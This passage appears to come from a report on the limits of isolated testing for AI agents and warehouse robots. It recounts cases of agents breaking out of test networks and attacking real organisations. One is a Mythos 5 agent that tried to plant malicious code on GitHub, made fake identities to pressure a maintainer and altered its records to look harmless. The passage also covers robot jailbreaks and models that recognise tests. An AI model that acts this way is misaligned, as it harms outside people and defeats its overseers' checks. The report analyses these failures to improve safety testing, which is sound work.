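The other two models look somewhat better. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model stopped by itself, but it continued in most replays, so Anthropic suspects that the good outcome was partly luck. These percentages are rough because language models graded most of the replays, and Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute figures.

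The main lesson about isolation comes from the prompt, in which Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and did not say which systems they could attack. The statement about internet access was harmless while the network was closed, but it gave the models a reason to treat every real company as part of the exercise once the network was open. Anthropic thinks that a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept the models off the internet. The reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript also misled a new monitor that Anthropic later ran on it, which concluded that the environment was simulated and raised no alarm. A developer should therefore write the instructions for an isolated test, and set up its monitoring, as if the isolation might fail.

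### Meta, Google and a second escape at OpenAI

Less is known about the other cases. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Reuters (2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular that gave the model internet access Meta had not intended. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, names the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it changed the victim's internal systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement brief and vague.

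Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running record of such incidents, quotes a report that Google had confirmed its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. The report came out after Meta's announcement, so the public learned of the hacks at least two months after they happened, though this doesn't show when Google found out.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. The query was trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened two months after that attack, and OpenAI had spent the time strengthening its network controls.

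### Were these failures of isolation or of configuration?

Anthropic's July report described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The later assessment is much harsher on the models but still says that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) likewise distinguishes the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta from OpenAI's case, where an agent exploited an unknown vulnerability. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the remedies for the Hugging Face attack are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new.

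Misconfiguration largely explains these failures. A complete air gap, with a stock of packages already inside, would have closed the network route in OpenAI's case too. But the first premise of the argument for isolated testing is that a particular network is isolated on a particular day. A company can only install machines and settings that it believes will isolate the network, and at Anthropic that belief was wrong for months. Attributing a failure to misconfiguration doesn't make the next network any more trustworthy.

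Misconfiguration also explains OpenAI's case poorly. The block on direct internet access worked as intended, but OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the restriction "proved insufficient" because the agents could reach shared services with their own connections. Calling that misconfiguration would stretch the word to cover any flaw later found in permitted software.

Different types of failure need different remedies. Testers can easily find a wrong configuration by trying every route from inside the test network to the outside before the test starts. Anthropic says that careful checks of this kind would have helped. The same check would miss a flaw in a permitted service, because the service behaves properly until something exploits it. Testers can either remove that service or put a second, independent barrier behind it. If each of two barriers fails in one test out of 20, and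 the failures are independent, both fail in one test out of 400. If one team sets up both barriers from the same mistaken diagram, both fail in close to one test out of 20.

Both remedies can fail if each organisation assumes that the other has done the checking. One named person should test the boundary from the inside, whichever company built it.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a more pessimistic view among researchers, that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. This view is most convincing for agents that need package stores, browsers and shared storage, because each is another permitted service, and less convincing for a system that can complete its whole test with nothing connected.

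### What carries over to robots

Permitted services create nearly the same problem for the warehouse robot. Like Artifactory, its update server and planning model are services that the robot may use and that can reach the internet. A shared server can also connect robots that the company wants to test separately. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, generalizes the problem by replacing the package store with email or shared documents and the test runs with personal agents. He argues that the result has everything a worm needs. Two robots whose planners read and write the same task records have a similar channel, although the planners would need to be quite capable to exploit it.

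Misunderstandings between organisations are probably more likely in robot tests. Anthropic's tests involved two companies, while a test of the warehouse robot could involve its maker, the provider of the planning model, the firm that installed the network and the owner of the hall. Each could correctly say that its own part has no open connection and still be wrong to assume that the whole setup is isolated.

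Most of the agents' behaviour does not carry over to robots. The robot's movement policy cannot run commands, so it cannot search a server for flaws. The planner could do so if it is a general language model that can run code. But Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models tasks that involved breaking into machines, with safeguards off, which nobody asks of a warehouse planner. OpenAI's most active agents also had far more computing time than its products allow.

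Companies usually make tests in an air-gapped hall realistic by copying cloud software into the hall. This is a problem with the planner, because it places the most capable software in the system inside the boundary. They should give the copy only the tools it needs to choose shelves and sequences, which don't include a command line.

Robots are more likely to break isolation by ordinary means, such as a forgotten radio or telemetry that starts by itself. The 2026 cases harmed data and computers, and no machine moved because of them, but an outsider who reached a 60 kg robot through a supposedly closed network could injure someone in the hall. Software agents are also being connected to machinery. Anthropic is previewing a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory devices.

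### Why the counts give no failure rate

The rate of incidents per run depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, the count was seven runs in roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The models had not become safer between the two counts. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts from other activities, many of which had nothing to do with hacking.

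A useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the network was open without anyone knowing, and neither figure gives that. The numerator is also uncertain because it includes only the cases the searches found, and the first search missed one.

The incidents are not independent. Four of Anthropic's seven runs attacked the same company in the same evaluation. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all involve Irregular, so a few shared mistakes could account for most of the list. OpenAI's July case could count as one failure, because one service was flawed, or as 1,200, because that many agents used the message board. Companies also choose what to look for and what to disclose, and Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had published. The UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident with Mythos 5, but the institute had switched on internet access, so that case was not a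 failure of isolation.

Small changes in the set-up can also greatly affect test results. OpenAI built a new evaluation after the incident and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A rate measured in one set-up could therefore be wrong by that factor in another. The Decoder reports that METR thinks independent investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search training data for similar incidents, among other things, to do better.

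The warehouse company can at least record how often isolation leaks in its own hall, though the data accumulate slowly. Suppose it checks the isolation weekly for three months and finds no leak in 12 checks. If the weeks are independent and the check never misses a leak, the result is still compatible with a leak in up to 22% of weeks at the usual 95% confidence level.

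## Whether behaviour in isolation predicts behaviour online

Even if the warehouse company's test hall is completely isolated from outside networks, the test is useful only if the robot's behaviour there predicts its behaviour online. Representativeness is the degree to which the two match, and stricter isolation often reduces it.

Assume for now that nobody changes the parameters θ after the test, so that only the observations o can differ. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, give a definition that makes the problem precise. They treat the places and tasks a robot will face as a distribution D and define the policy's performance as its average score over D:

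μ = E_{X∼D}[Y(X)]

Here X is one environment drawn from D, and Y(X) could be 1 if the robot succeeds there and 0 if it fails. Trials in the hall estimate μ for the hall, but they estimate μ for the warehouse only if everything that affects the outcome has the same distribution in both places.

### Evidence from robot simulators

Direct comparisons of the same robot on an isolated network and online are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of simulation. Real trials are slow, so robotics researchers have often checked whether simulation can replace them.

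*RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a neural network simulator and compared their scores with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with real robots. The correlation was 0.989, where 1 is perfect. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks. *PolaRiS* (2025) matched six real scenes with simulated copies and also found a strong correlation, although each policy had only 20 real runs per scene.

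Someone could reasonably use these simulators to choose between policies, but deciding whether a robot is safe enough to connect requires a failure rate, which a correlation does not provide. Suppose three policies succeed in 95%, 85% and 75% of simulated runs, and in 85%, 75% and 65% of real ones. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the best policy fails three times as often as the simulation suggested. *WorldComposer* is more useful for a safety decision because its simulated and real success rates were nearly equal as well as correlated, but the comparison covered only three tasks. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by improving its simulated score. Badithela and colleagues conclude that simulation results alone cannot support rigorous claims about real performance.

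An isolated hall avoids much of this problem, because its floor, its boxes and the robot's weight are real. *X2Real* (2026) notes that trials on a real robot naturally include sensor noise, physical contact and the quirks of the hardware. Tests in a hall with the right floor and loads are probably a good predictor of how the warehouse robot's movement policy, which runs on board, will behave online. The doubts are mostly about the planner and what reaches the robot from outside.

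### Missing and imitated cloud services

A copy of the planner lets the company test more than walking and carrying, but the copy may differ from the original in ways that affect the result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had this difficulty with Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to see whether models could break into a well-defended network by themselves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no real users, no staff watching for intruders and no cloud identity provider, the outside service many organisations use to check who is logging in. AISI also turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly inside the virtual machines. A misconfigured router let the models start closer to their goal than AISI intended.

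Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Most of the known differences between the simulated network and a real one made the simulated network easier to attack.

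A robot's test hall can be too easy in the same way. The hall's copy of the planner serves one robot and never has a queue of requests, whereas the original may serve hundreds. The hall can also be too hard, for example if the copy lacks the stock records that the original uses to find a shelf. The company cannot tell whether the test is too easy or too hard without comparing the copy with the original.

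### Delays and dropped links

A planner inside the hall answers quickly, but one reached over the internet may not. Suppose the robot walks at 1 m/s while it waits for a plan based on its last camera image. After a delay of 0.1 seconds it has moved 10 cm, but after 2 seconds it has moved 2 m, and someone may have stepped into the aisle that the image showed as empty. The onboard controller should still avoid the person, but the plan may be useless by then, so the robot needs a rule for what to do next. It also needs a rule for losing the connection halfway through lifting a box. Neither rule is tested if the link in the hall never slows or fails.

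The difference in network delays and dropped connections is the easiest to remove. Engineers can add delays to the test hall's network and cut the link at awkward moments, such as when the robot is turning with a load. They need measurements from the real site to do this well, because delays tend to cluster. A daily average would not show ten minutes of long delays at the start of a shift, when everyone's devices connect at once.

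### People who mislead the robot

Testers normally want the robot to do its job, but some of the people it meets after deployment may not. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes how he and colleagues used only text to get a range of robots controlled by language models to do hazardous things. The robots refused openly malicious commands but complied when the researchers disguised the purpose of the request.

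Other researchers have found the same weakness. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes BadRobot, a study that used spoken requests. Its 230 malicious queries included physical harm, privacy violations and sabotage. Several well-known systems for controlling robots with language models were susceptible, and robots blocked emergency exits and deliberately collided with people. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports that the conversational system of Unitree's Go2 applied its safety restrictions inconsistently across languages, so a test in one language may not predict the robot's behaviour in another.

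*AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists several routes of attack besides speech, including text in the camera's view, web pages, the robot's stored memory and messages from other AI agents. An isolated network removes the web pages and the outside agents, so a test there can't show how the robot handles them. *AuthGuard-R* also points to attacks that keep a robot stopped or distracted with false but plausible warnings, which a test that counts only dangerous movements would miss.

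Barez argues that no factory bench test can predict what an internet-trained model will do when it meets an unfamiliar object in a messy human setting. He is probably right about any single encounter. But his own results came from tests, which suggests that a company can find much of this weakness in an isolated hall if it pays people to try to mislead the robot. Those people will know current methods and have a few weeks, while the public has years and can share whatever works. A robot's exposure also depends on its design. A warehouse planner that takes orders only from the stock system gives strangers fewer ways to mislead it than a robot that chats with visitors.

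### Other robots and the public

Barez also describes a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. It followed a pre-mapped route in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. The time shows how well the robot can run, but it is poor evidence of how it would get through a crowd. Testing a robot in a hall without bystanders has the same limitation.

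A test with one robot also cannot show how robots affect each other. Two robots form one pair that could block an aisle or compete for a shelf, and 40 robots form 780 such pairs. Many pairs will rarely meet, but robots that share a planner can affect each other from opposite ends of the building.

The length of a test also affects how well it predicts later behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model. The most concerning behaviours appeared only in monitored use inside the company, not in the earlier tests. Anthropic found it hard to test long-running work on a network in a short period. This evidence comes from a software agent, but a warehouse planner will also run for months and build up a history of past tasks that no short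 test gives it.

### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a movement policy, a planner built on a language model may be able to tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to sort 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The results were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. The study did not address whether a model raises the question without being asked or acts on the answer.

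Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises findings on both sides. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues ran a similar experiment on open-weight models and found small effects at most. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the improvement OpenAI measured after training a model against covert behaviour came from the model's greater awareness of its situation.

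Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well in a simulation because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing there has consequences. The Anthropic incidents involved models treating a live network as a simulation. The equivalent in a warehouse would be a planner that treated a real aisle as a simulated one.

Developers often look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. A low rate would not rule out awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges of its own model. That model's developers also counted such remarks in real use, and the rate on most of their safety tests was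 close to the normal rate there. This comparison is better evidence that the tests were realistic than the test rate alone.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. Suppose an order for 400 left-handed gloves makes the planner suspect a test. If the real warehouse gets orders like that, the planner will be suspicious there too, so the test is still representative. But if the planner is suspicious because no outside server ever responds, that clue disappears when the robot goes online. An air gap is one such clue, and removing them all is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who a human operator was.

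For a planner that only chooses shelves, an unrealistic copy of the stock system is a bigger concern than the planner detecting that it is being tested. Detection becomes a more serious concern if the planner is a general model that can inspect its own network.

### The UK institute's test with the internet on

In a July 2026 test, AISI gave software agents a hacking exercise on two simulated company networks and deliberately left the real internet available, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI also had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

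| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but describes the margin as narrow in several cases because avoiding harm depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

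The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour.

AISI attributes part of the behaviour to its own set-up. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task was impossible within the permitted scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI says it had not specifically told the agents to keep away from real people, but OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope.

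Later experiments suggest that a clearer warning might not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that AISI restarted the model with a summary of its work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

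The count of 10 runs in 122 is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because AISI chose hard tasks and ran them with the filters off. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### What a sealed test would have shown

On a sealed network, the agents would have had no access to GitHub and no maintainer to deceive, so AISI would have recorded no unsanctioned actions against outsiders. The logs might have shown some blocked connections, but an agent looking for tools also produces those. AISI writes that it did not anticipate the extent and severity of what happened, so it would have had little reason to investigate them.

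A sealed network would also have lacked the coincidences that directed the attack. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because keywords and internet addresses happened to match. A designer copying the internet would probably not think to include those two people.

AISI later built a simulated version, which put no live system at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a comparable attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A test with no real connections can therefore reveal this behaviour, as long as it has imitation developers and an imitation code site, which AISI knew to include because of what had happened in July.

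The live test's realism let AISI discover a behaviour it had not thought to test for, but strangers who had not agreed to take part bore the risk. Diario TI relays Ava Callegari's argument that a closed environment can hide what a system is capable of, but that realism does not justify experiments on other people's infrastructure. AISI seems to have reached a similar view. It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and Mathur quotes it as saying that it ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

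Unrestricted access in July was not worth the risk, because AISI could have kept much of the realism by permitting only a short list of sites and having someone watch the runs live. Internet access is easier to justify for a warehouse robot, because a planner that can only choose shelves and sequences has few ways to harm a stranger over the internet. Connecting it would also expose it to real delays and services, which the hall lacks. The people most at risk are those within reach of the robot, and a fence protects them whether or not the robot is online.

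### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes n trials in the hall without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate there is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, because a robot that fails in 1% of trials would still complete 300 without a failure about one time in 20. Badithela and colleagues note that most research studies use few trials, such as 20 to 40. The bound is 14% after 20 clean trials and 7% after 40.

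The bound covers only conditions like those in the trials. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about AI testing in general, that statistical predictions hold for tasks drawn from the same set. So let q be the share of deployment that involves conditions the isolated network cannot reproduce. The overall failure rate is

(1 − q) × p_hall + q × p_other

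where p_hall is the failure rate in conditions the hall reproduces and p_other is the rate in the rest. The trials limit p_hall to about 3/n. They give no information about p_other, which could be as high as 1. The overall bound is therefore

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

| Clean trials in the hall | q = 0 | q = 1% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00% | 1.99% | 5.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.10% | 5.10% |
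| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

With q at 5%, running ten times as many trials lowers the bound from 5.95% to about 5.1%. No number of trials can bring it below 5%, because the second term does not contain n. A robot that never fails in the hall but always fails in the conditions the hall leaves out would have a perfect record after 300 trials or 300,000, so a perfect record cannot rule out such a robot.

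The bound is a worst case. A robot that copes with most of the missing conditions would fail far less than 5% of the time, but the company needs evidence from those conditions to show it. Sixty trials without a failure in the missing conditions would limit p_other to 5%, which adds only 0.25 percentage points to the total. Combined with the original 300 trials in the hall, they would lower the overall bound to 1.2%, a much larger reduction than another 2,700 trials in the hall would give. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the total is at least 90%.

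Estimating q is harder than using it. The company could examine logs from robots already online and count the tasks with a long delay, a lost connection or a stranger giving instructions, but the count would include only the differences that someone thought to log. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, about its own tests, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

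An attacker also makes q unstable, whereas the formula assumes that missing conditions arrive at a fixed rate. Someone who finds a sentence that misleads the robot can repeat it all day to every robot in the fleet, so a condition that occurred in 0.1% of last month's tasks could occur in most of tomorrow's. For deliberate attacks, the company should consider whether an attack works and how much harm it could do, and give much less weight to how often it has happened.

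### What a simulated internet adds

A company can reply that it need not accept a q of 5%, because it can build copies of the cloud services, add delays, play recorded traffic from other robots and have testers act as hostile strangers. If this lowers q to 1%, the bound after 300 clean trials falls from 5.95% to 1.99%. This is a good reply, and for delays and lost connections it is close to a complete answer.

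But a copy reduces q only if the robot behaves the same way with the copy as with the original. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real. Copies also contain mistakes, as the router in Zero Energy did, and go out of date when the original services change.

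Designers of a simulated internet can copy only what they know about, so the simulation works best on the part of q that people already understand. AISI calls the task of spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". The company may believe it has reduced q to 1% when it has reduced only the part it could list.

Checking a copy requires some trials with the real thing. Badithela and colleagues show how to combine the two for simulated and real robot trials. They run a small number of environments both ways, measure the average difference and use it to correct a much larger set of simulated results:

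estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in 97% of 1,000 runs with the simulated internet. In 50 paired runs, it succeeds 48 times with the simulation and 45 times online, a difference of 6 percentage points. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 91%, with a margin of error that depends heavily on the 50 pairs. In their experiments, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach similar bounds, though in one case the simulation was too inaccurate to help. Even with that saving, most of the real trials are still needed, and for a simulated internet they have to take place online.

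## Learning and updates after the test

The failure-rate bounds in the previous section describe one fixed set of parameters θ, but a connected learning robot's parameters may soon change. When they do, the third premise, that the robot tested is the robot deployed, starts to fail. The premise can also fail while the robot itself stays the same, if a supplier changes the model in the cloud.

### Tay

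Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of a learning system that went wrong after its tests. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24, and expected it to improve by talking to them. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating users' racist and political remarks within hours, and eventually produced its own. BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours.

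On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay, filtered its output and run large user studies. Microsoft also had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with 40 million users. Lee blamed the attack on Tay on a coordinated group of users. He wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

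Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. Tay made some of its worst posts because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Lee did not explain how much of the rest came from changes in the software. But Tay shows that if a system learns from the people it meets after release, hostile people can influence what it learns.

### What an earlier test still proves

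If the warehouse company freezes the policy, the test result holds for as long as conditions resemble those in the hall. The hardware still ages, and a worn joint changes the effect of the same command. The robot's behavior may also change while the policy's parameters θ stay frozen. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot policy π_θ(a | o, h) that improves at a task with fixed parameters, because it takes the history h of its earlier attempts and rewards as an extra input. A test that starts with an empty h is poor evidence of how the same robot will behave after a month of work. The company would have to clear the history regularly or test the robot with long histories already loaded.

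A weekly update replaces θ with new parameters. The old test remains good evidence about whatever the update doesn't change, such as the motors and the stop button, but only indirect evidence about the new policy. Most updates probably change little, but a small change in the parameters can greatly alter what the robot does in a few situations, and nobody can find those situations by comparing the old and new parameters. With periodic updates, each version exists as a file before any robot runs it, so the company can test it first. Faster updates remove that chance, because a single ten-minute trial takes far longer than *SOP* needs to deliver new parameters to its robots.

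When robots learn on the job, 40 robots soon have 40 different policies, none of which the company has tested. The earlier test covered the policy they all started with. It can also provide evidence about the learning method if the robots were learning during the test. For example, the company could let ten robots learn in the hall for a month, then test each one to see how far it has drifted and whether it has gotten worse. But those robots would learn only from what happens in the hall, and their experience after release can be very different, as Tay's users showed.

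A change to the cloud model is the hardest to notice, because every file on the robot stays the same. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, describes a navigation system that runs its large model on a remote workstation and only a small adapter on the robot. With this design, a supplier could replace most of the learned behaviour without changing anything on the robot. The warehouse robot's old test would still cover balance and walking, which run on board, but not the choice of shelf or the order of picking. It would only partly cover how planning and walking work together, since a new planner might choose routes with tighter turns than any the robot walked in the hall.

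### Gains and losses from learning in deployment

Companies have good reasons to let robots change after testing. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale, citing a method called RECAP. RECAP trains a second network to estimate how well a task is going, then uses it to calculate each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. The policy learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' corrections, all labelled by advantage. In *π∗0.6* (2025), which introduced the method, adding data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled the work they completed successfully in a given time when folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate.

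*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports final success rates of 93.3% to 99.2% on five tasks. The robots needed no expert demonstrations after the initial training. People only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The software then searched the successful attempts for moments that resembled the last few seconds before a failure, and trained the policy to copy what the robot had done in those moments.

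This is efficient, but a success label contains no information about safety. Suppose a robot packs a phone correctly after swinging its arm close to someone's head. The operator marks a success, and the swing becomes part of the example that the whole fleet learns from. To learn safely from deployment, a company would need a second label for near misses and a person or system to detect them.

Updates can also make a robot worse at the task it is practising. In *HELP* (2026), robots went through two rounds of updates on three tasks. The first round raised the success rate substantially but made the robots noticeably slower. The second improved both speed and success, so a test between the two rounds would have measured the robots at their slowest. On a task with a refrigerator, throughput went from 10 to 19 and then to 42. The extra speed may come partly from less hesitation and partly from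 faster movement, which matters for safety because a faster arm hits harder.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two ways of improving a policy with practice runs inside a learned simulator. One improved the policy on all four real-robot tasks, while the other brought no improvement or a decline on two of them, packing boxes and collecting pens. Each success rate came from 25 trials, so one trial changes the rate by 4 percentage points and a small decline could be chance. *Mulligan* (2026) compared versions more fairly on one of its tasks, routing a cable, by testing six rounds of learning on the same 50 starting positions, so no version had an easier set than another.

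A robot can also lose skills that it isn't practising, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One network holds all the skills, so training on new data can overwrite parameters that an older skill depends on. The gains above are for tasks that the robots practised, so they don't show whether the robots forgot other skills. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains on a rolling window of recent successes, which keeps the data manageable but drops older successes. If a warehouse robot met no wet floors all summer, the training data might contain no examples of one by autumn. The robot could then get worse at handling wet floors while its success rate on ordinary orders kept rising.

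### The cost of retesting

The obvious response is to repeat the test after every update. Suppose that a full test is 300 trials of 10 minutes each:

300 × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 robot-hours

50 robot-hours × 52 updates = 2,600 robot-hours a year

One robot and one tester working 40 hours a week could not finish the test before the next update arrived. A second robot would solve that, so the cost is high but not unreasonable for a maker that spreads it over a large fleet. It is much harder to justify for a single warehouse.

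This gives a fairly weak guarantee, which by the 3/n rule is a failure rate below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 500 robot-hours for each update, enough to keep three robots running day and night.

Testing many updates also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. If ten of the year's 52 updates fail dangerously in 1% of trials, the chance that at least one of them passes its test without a dangerous failure is about 40%.

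When failures are rare, checking only that an update is no worse than its predecessor takes more testing, not less. If the dangerous failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the company would need about 2,300 trials of each version, or nearly 390 robot-hours per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A fleet of 40 robots each doing 100 tasks a day would complete 4,000 tasks daily. It would produce the evidence much sooner than tests in the hall, but its failures would happen near people who are not taking part in a test.

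### Ways to reduce the cost

Freezing the policy removes the need to retest for learning, but it also stops the robot from learning anything more, which can make it less safe than it would have become. If the phone-packaging fleet had kept the policy it had before fleet learning, it would have continued to fail about twelve times as often as it did afterward. The company can't freeze all the software, because security faults like those in Unitree's robots need fixes. It can freeze the parameters and still install security patches, with a shorter test after each one.

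Another option is to limit what may change. The company could fix the movement policy and let only the planner learn, or put an ordinary program between the policy and the motors to cap speed, force and the area where the robot may walk. The program does not learn, so one thorough test of it stays valid through any number of updates to the policy. The caps rule out any improvement that needs more speed or space. They also cover only the hazards they were written for, so a humanoid limited to 1 m/s can still fall on someone.

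Testing only what an update affects works well for the planner. The company could send it 1,000 recorded orders with their camera images and check whether any plan breaks a rule, such as a route through a closed aisle. At three seconds a reply, this takes 50 minutes and no robot. Run every night, it would also catch many of the changes that a supplier makes without notice. The method works less well for a learned movement policy, where training on boxes can alter how the robot handles stairs, so choosing which trials to skip is itself a guess. A compromise is to run 60 trials each week, chosen to cover every skill, and the full 300 once a quarter:

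(48 × 10 robot-hours) + (4 × 50 robot-hours) = 680 robot-hours a year

That is about a quarter of the robot-hours needed for full weekly tests, but the company has to accept a bound of 5% in most weeks instead of 1%. Monthly updates with a full test would take slightly less time, 600 robot-hours, and keep the 1% bound, but the company might have to wait a month to release an improvement. For a 60 kg robot that works near people, the monthly schedule seems better, unless the updates fix something dangerous.

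Keeping an earlier version lets the company undo a bad update, but only after someone has noticed the problem. The company needs a complete copy, including any stored history and the version of the planner that the robot used at the time. A robot that learns on the job needs regular snapshots, since its last good version may exist nowhere else. The company can return to an earlier version of a cloud planner only if the supplier still runs the old model.

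### What European law requires

Two EU laws deal with machines that keep learning, and amendments in July 2026 changed how they interact. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and their instructions to state how accurate they are. Systems that keep learning after release must also be built to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which their biased outputs become inputs for later learning. A fleet that learns from its own successful attempts has this structure by design. If the planner avoids one aisle, the fleet collects no experience there, and the next version is even less likely to use it. Article 15 also calls for measures against data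 poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

Article 15 does not apply directly to the warehouse robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk duties to avoid overlap with the separate machinery law. It requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law instead. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should therefore not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

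| Date | What takes effect | Effect on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments | Article 15 no longer reaches it directly |
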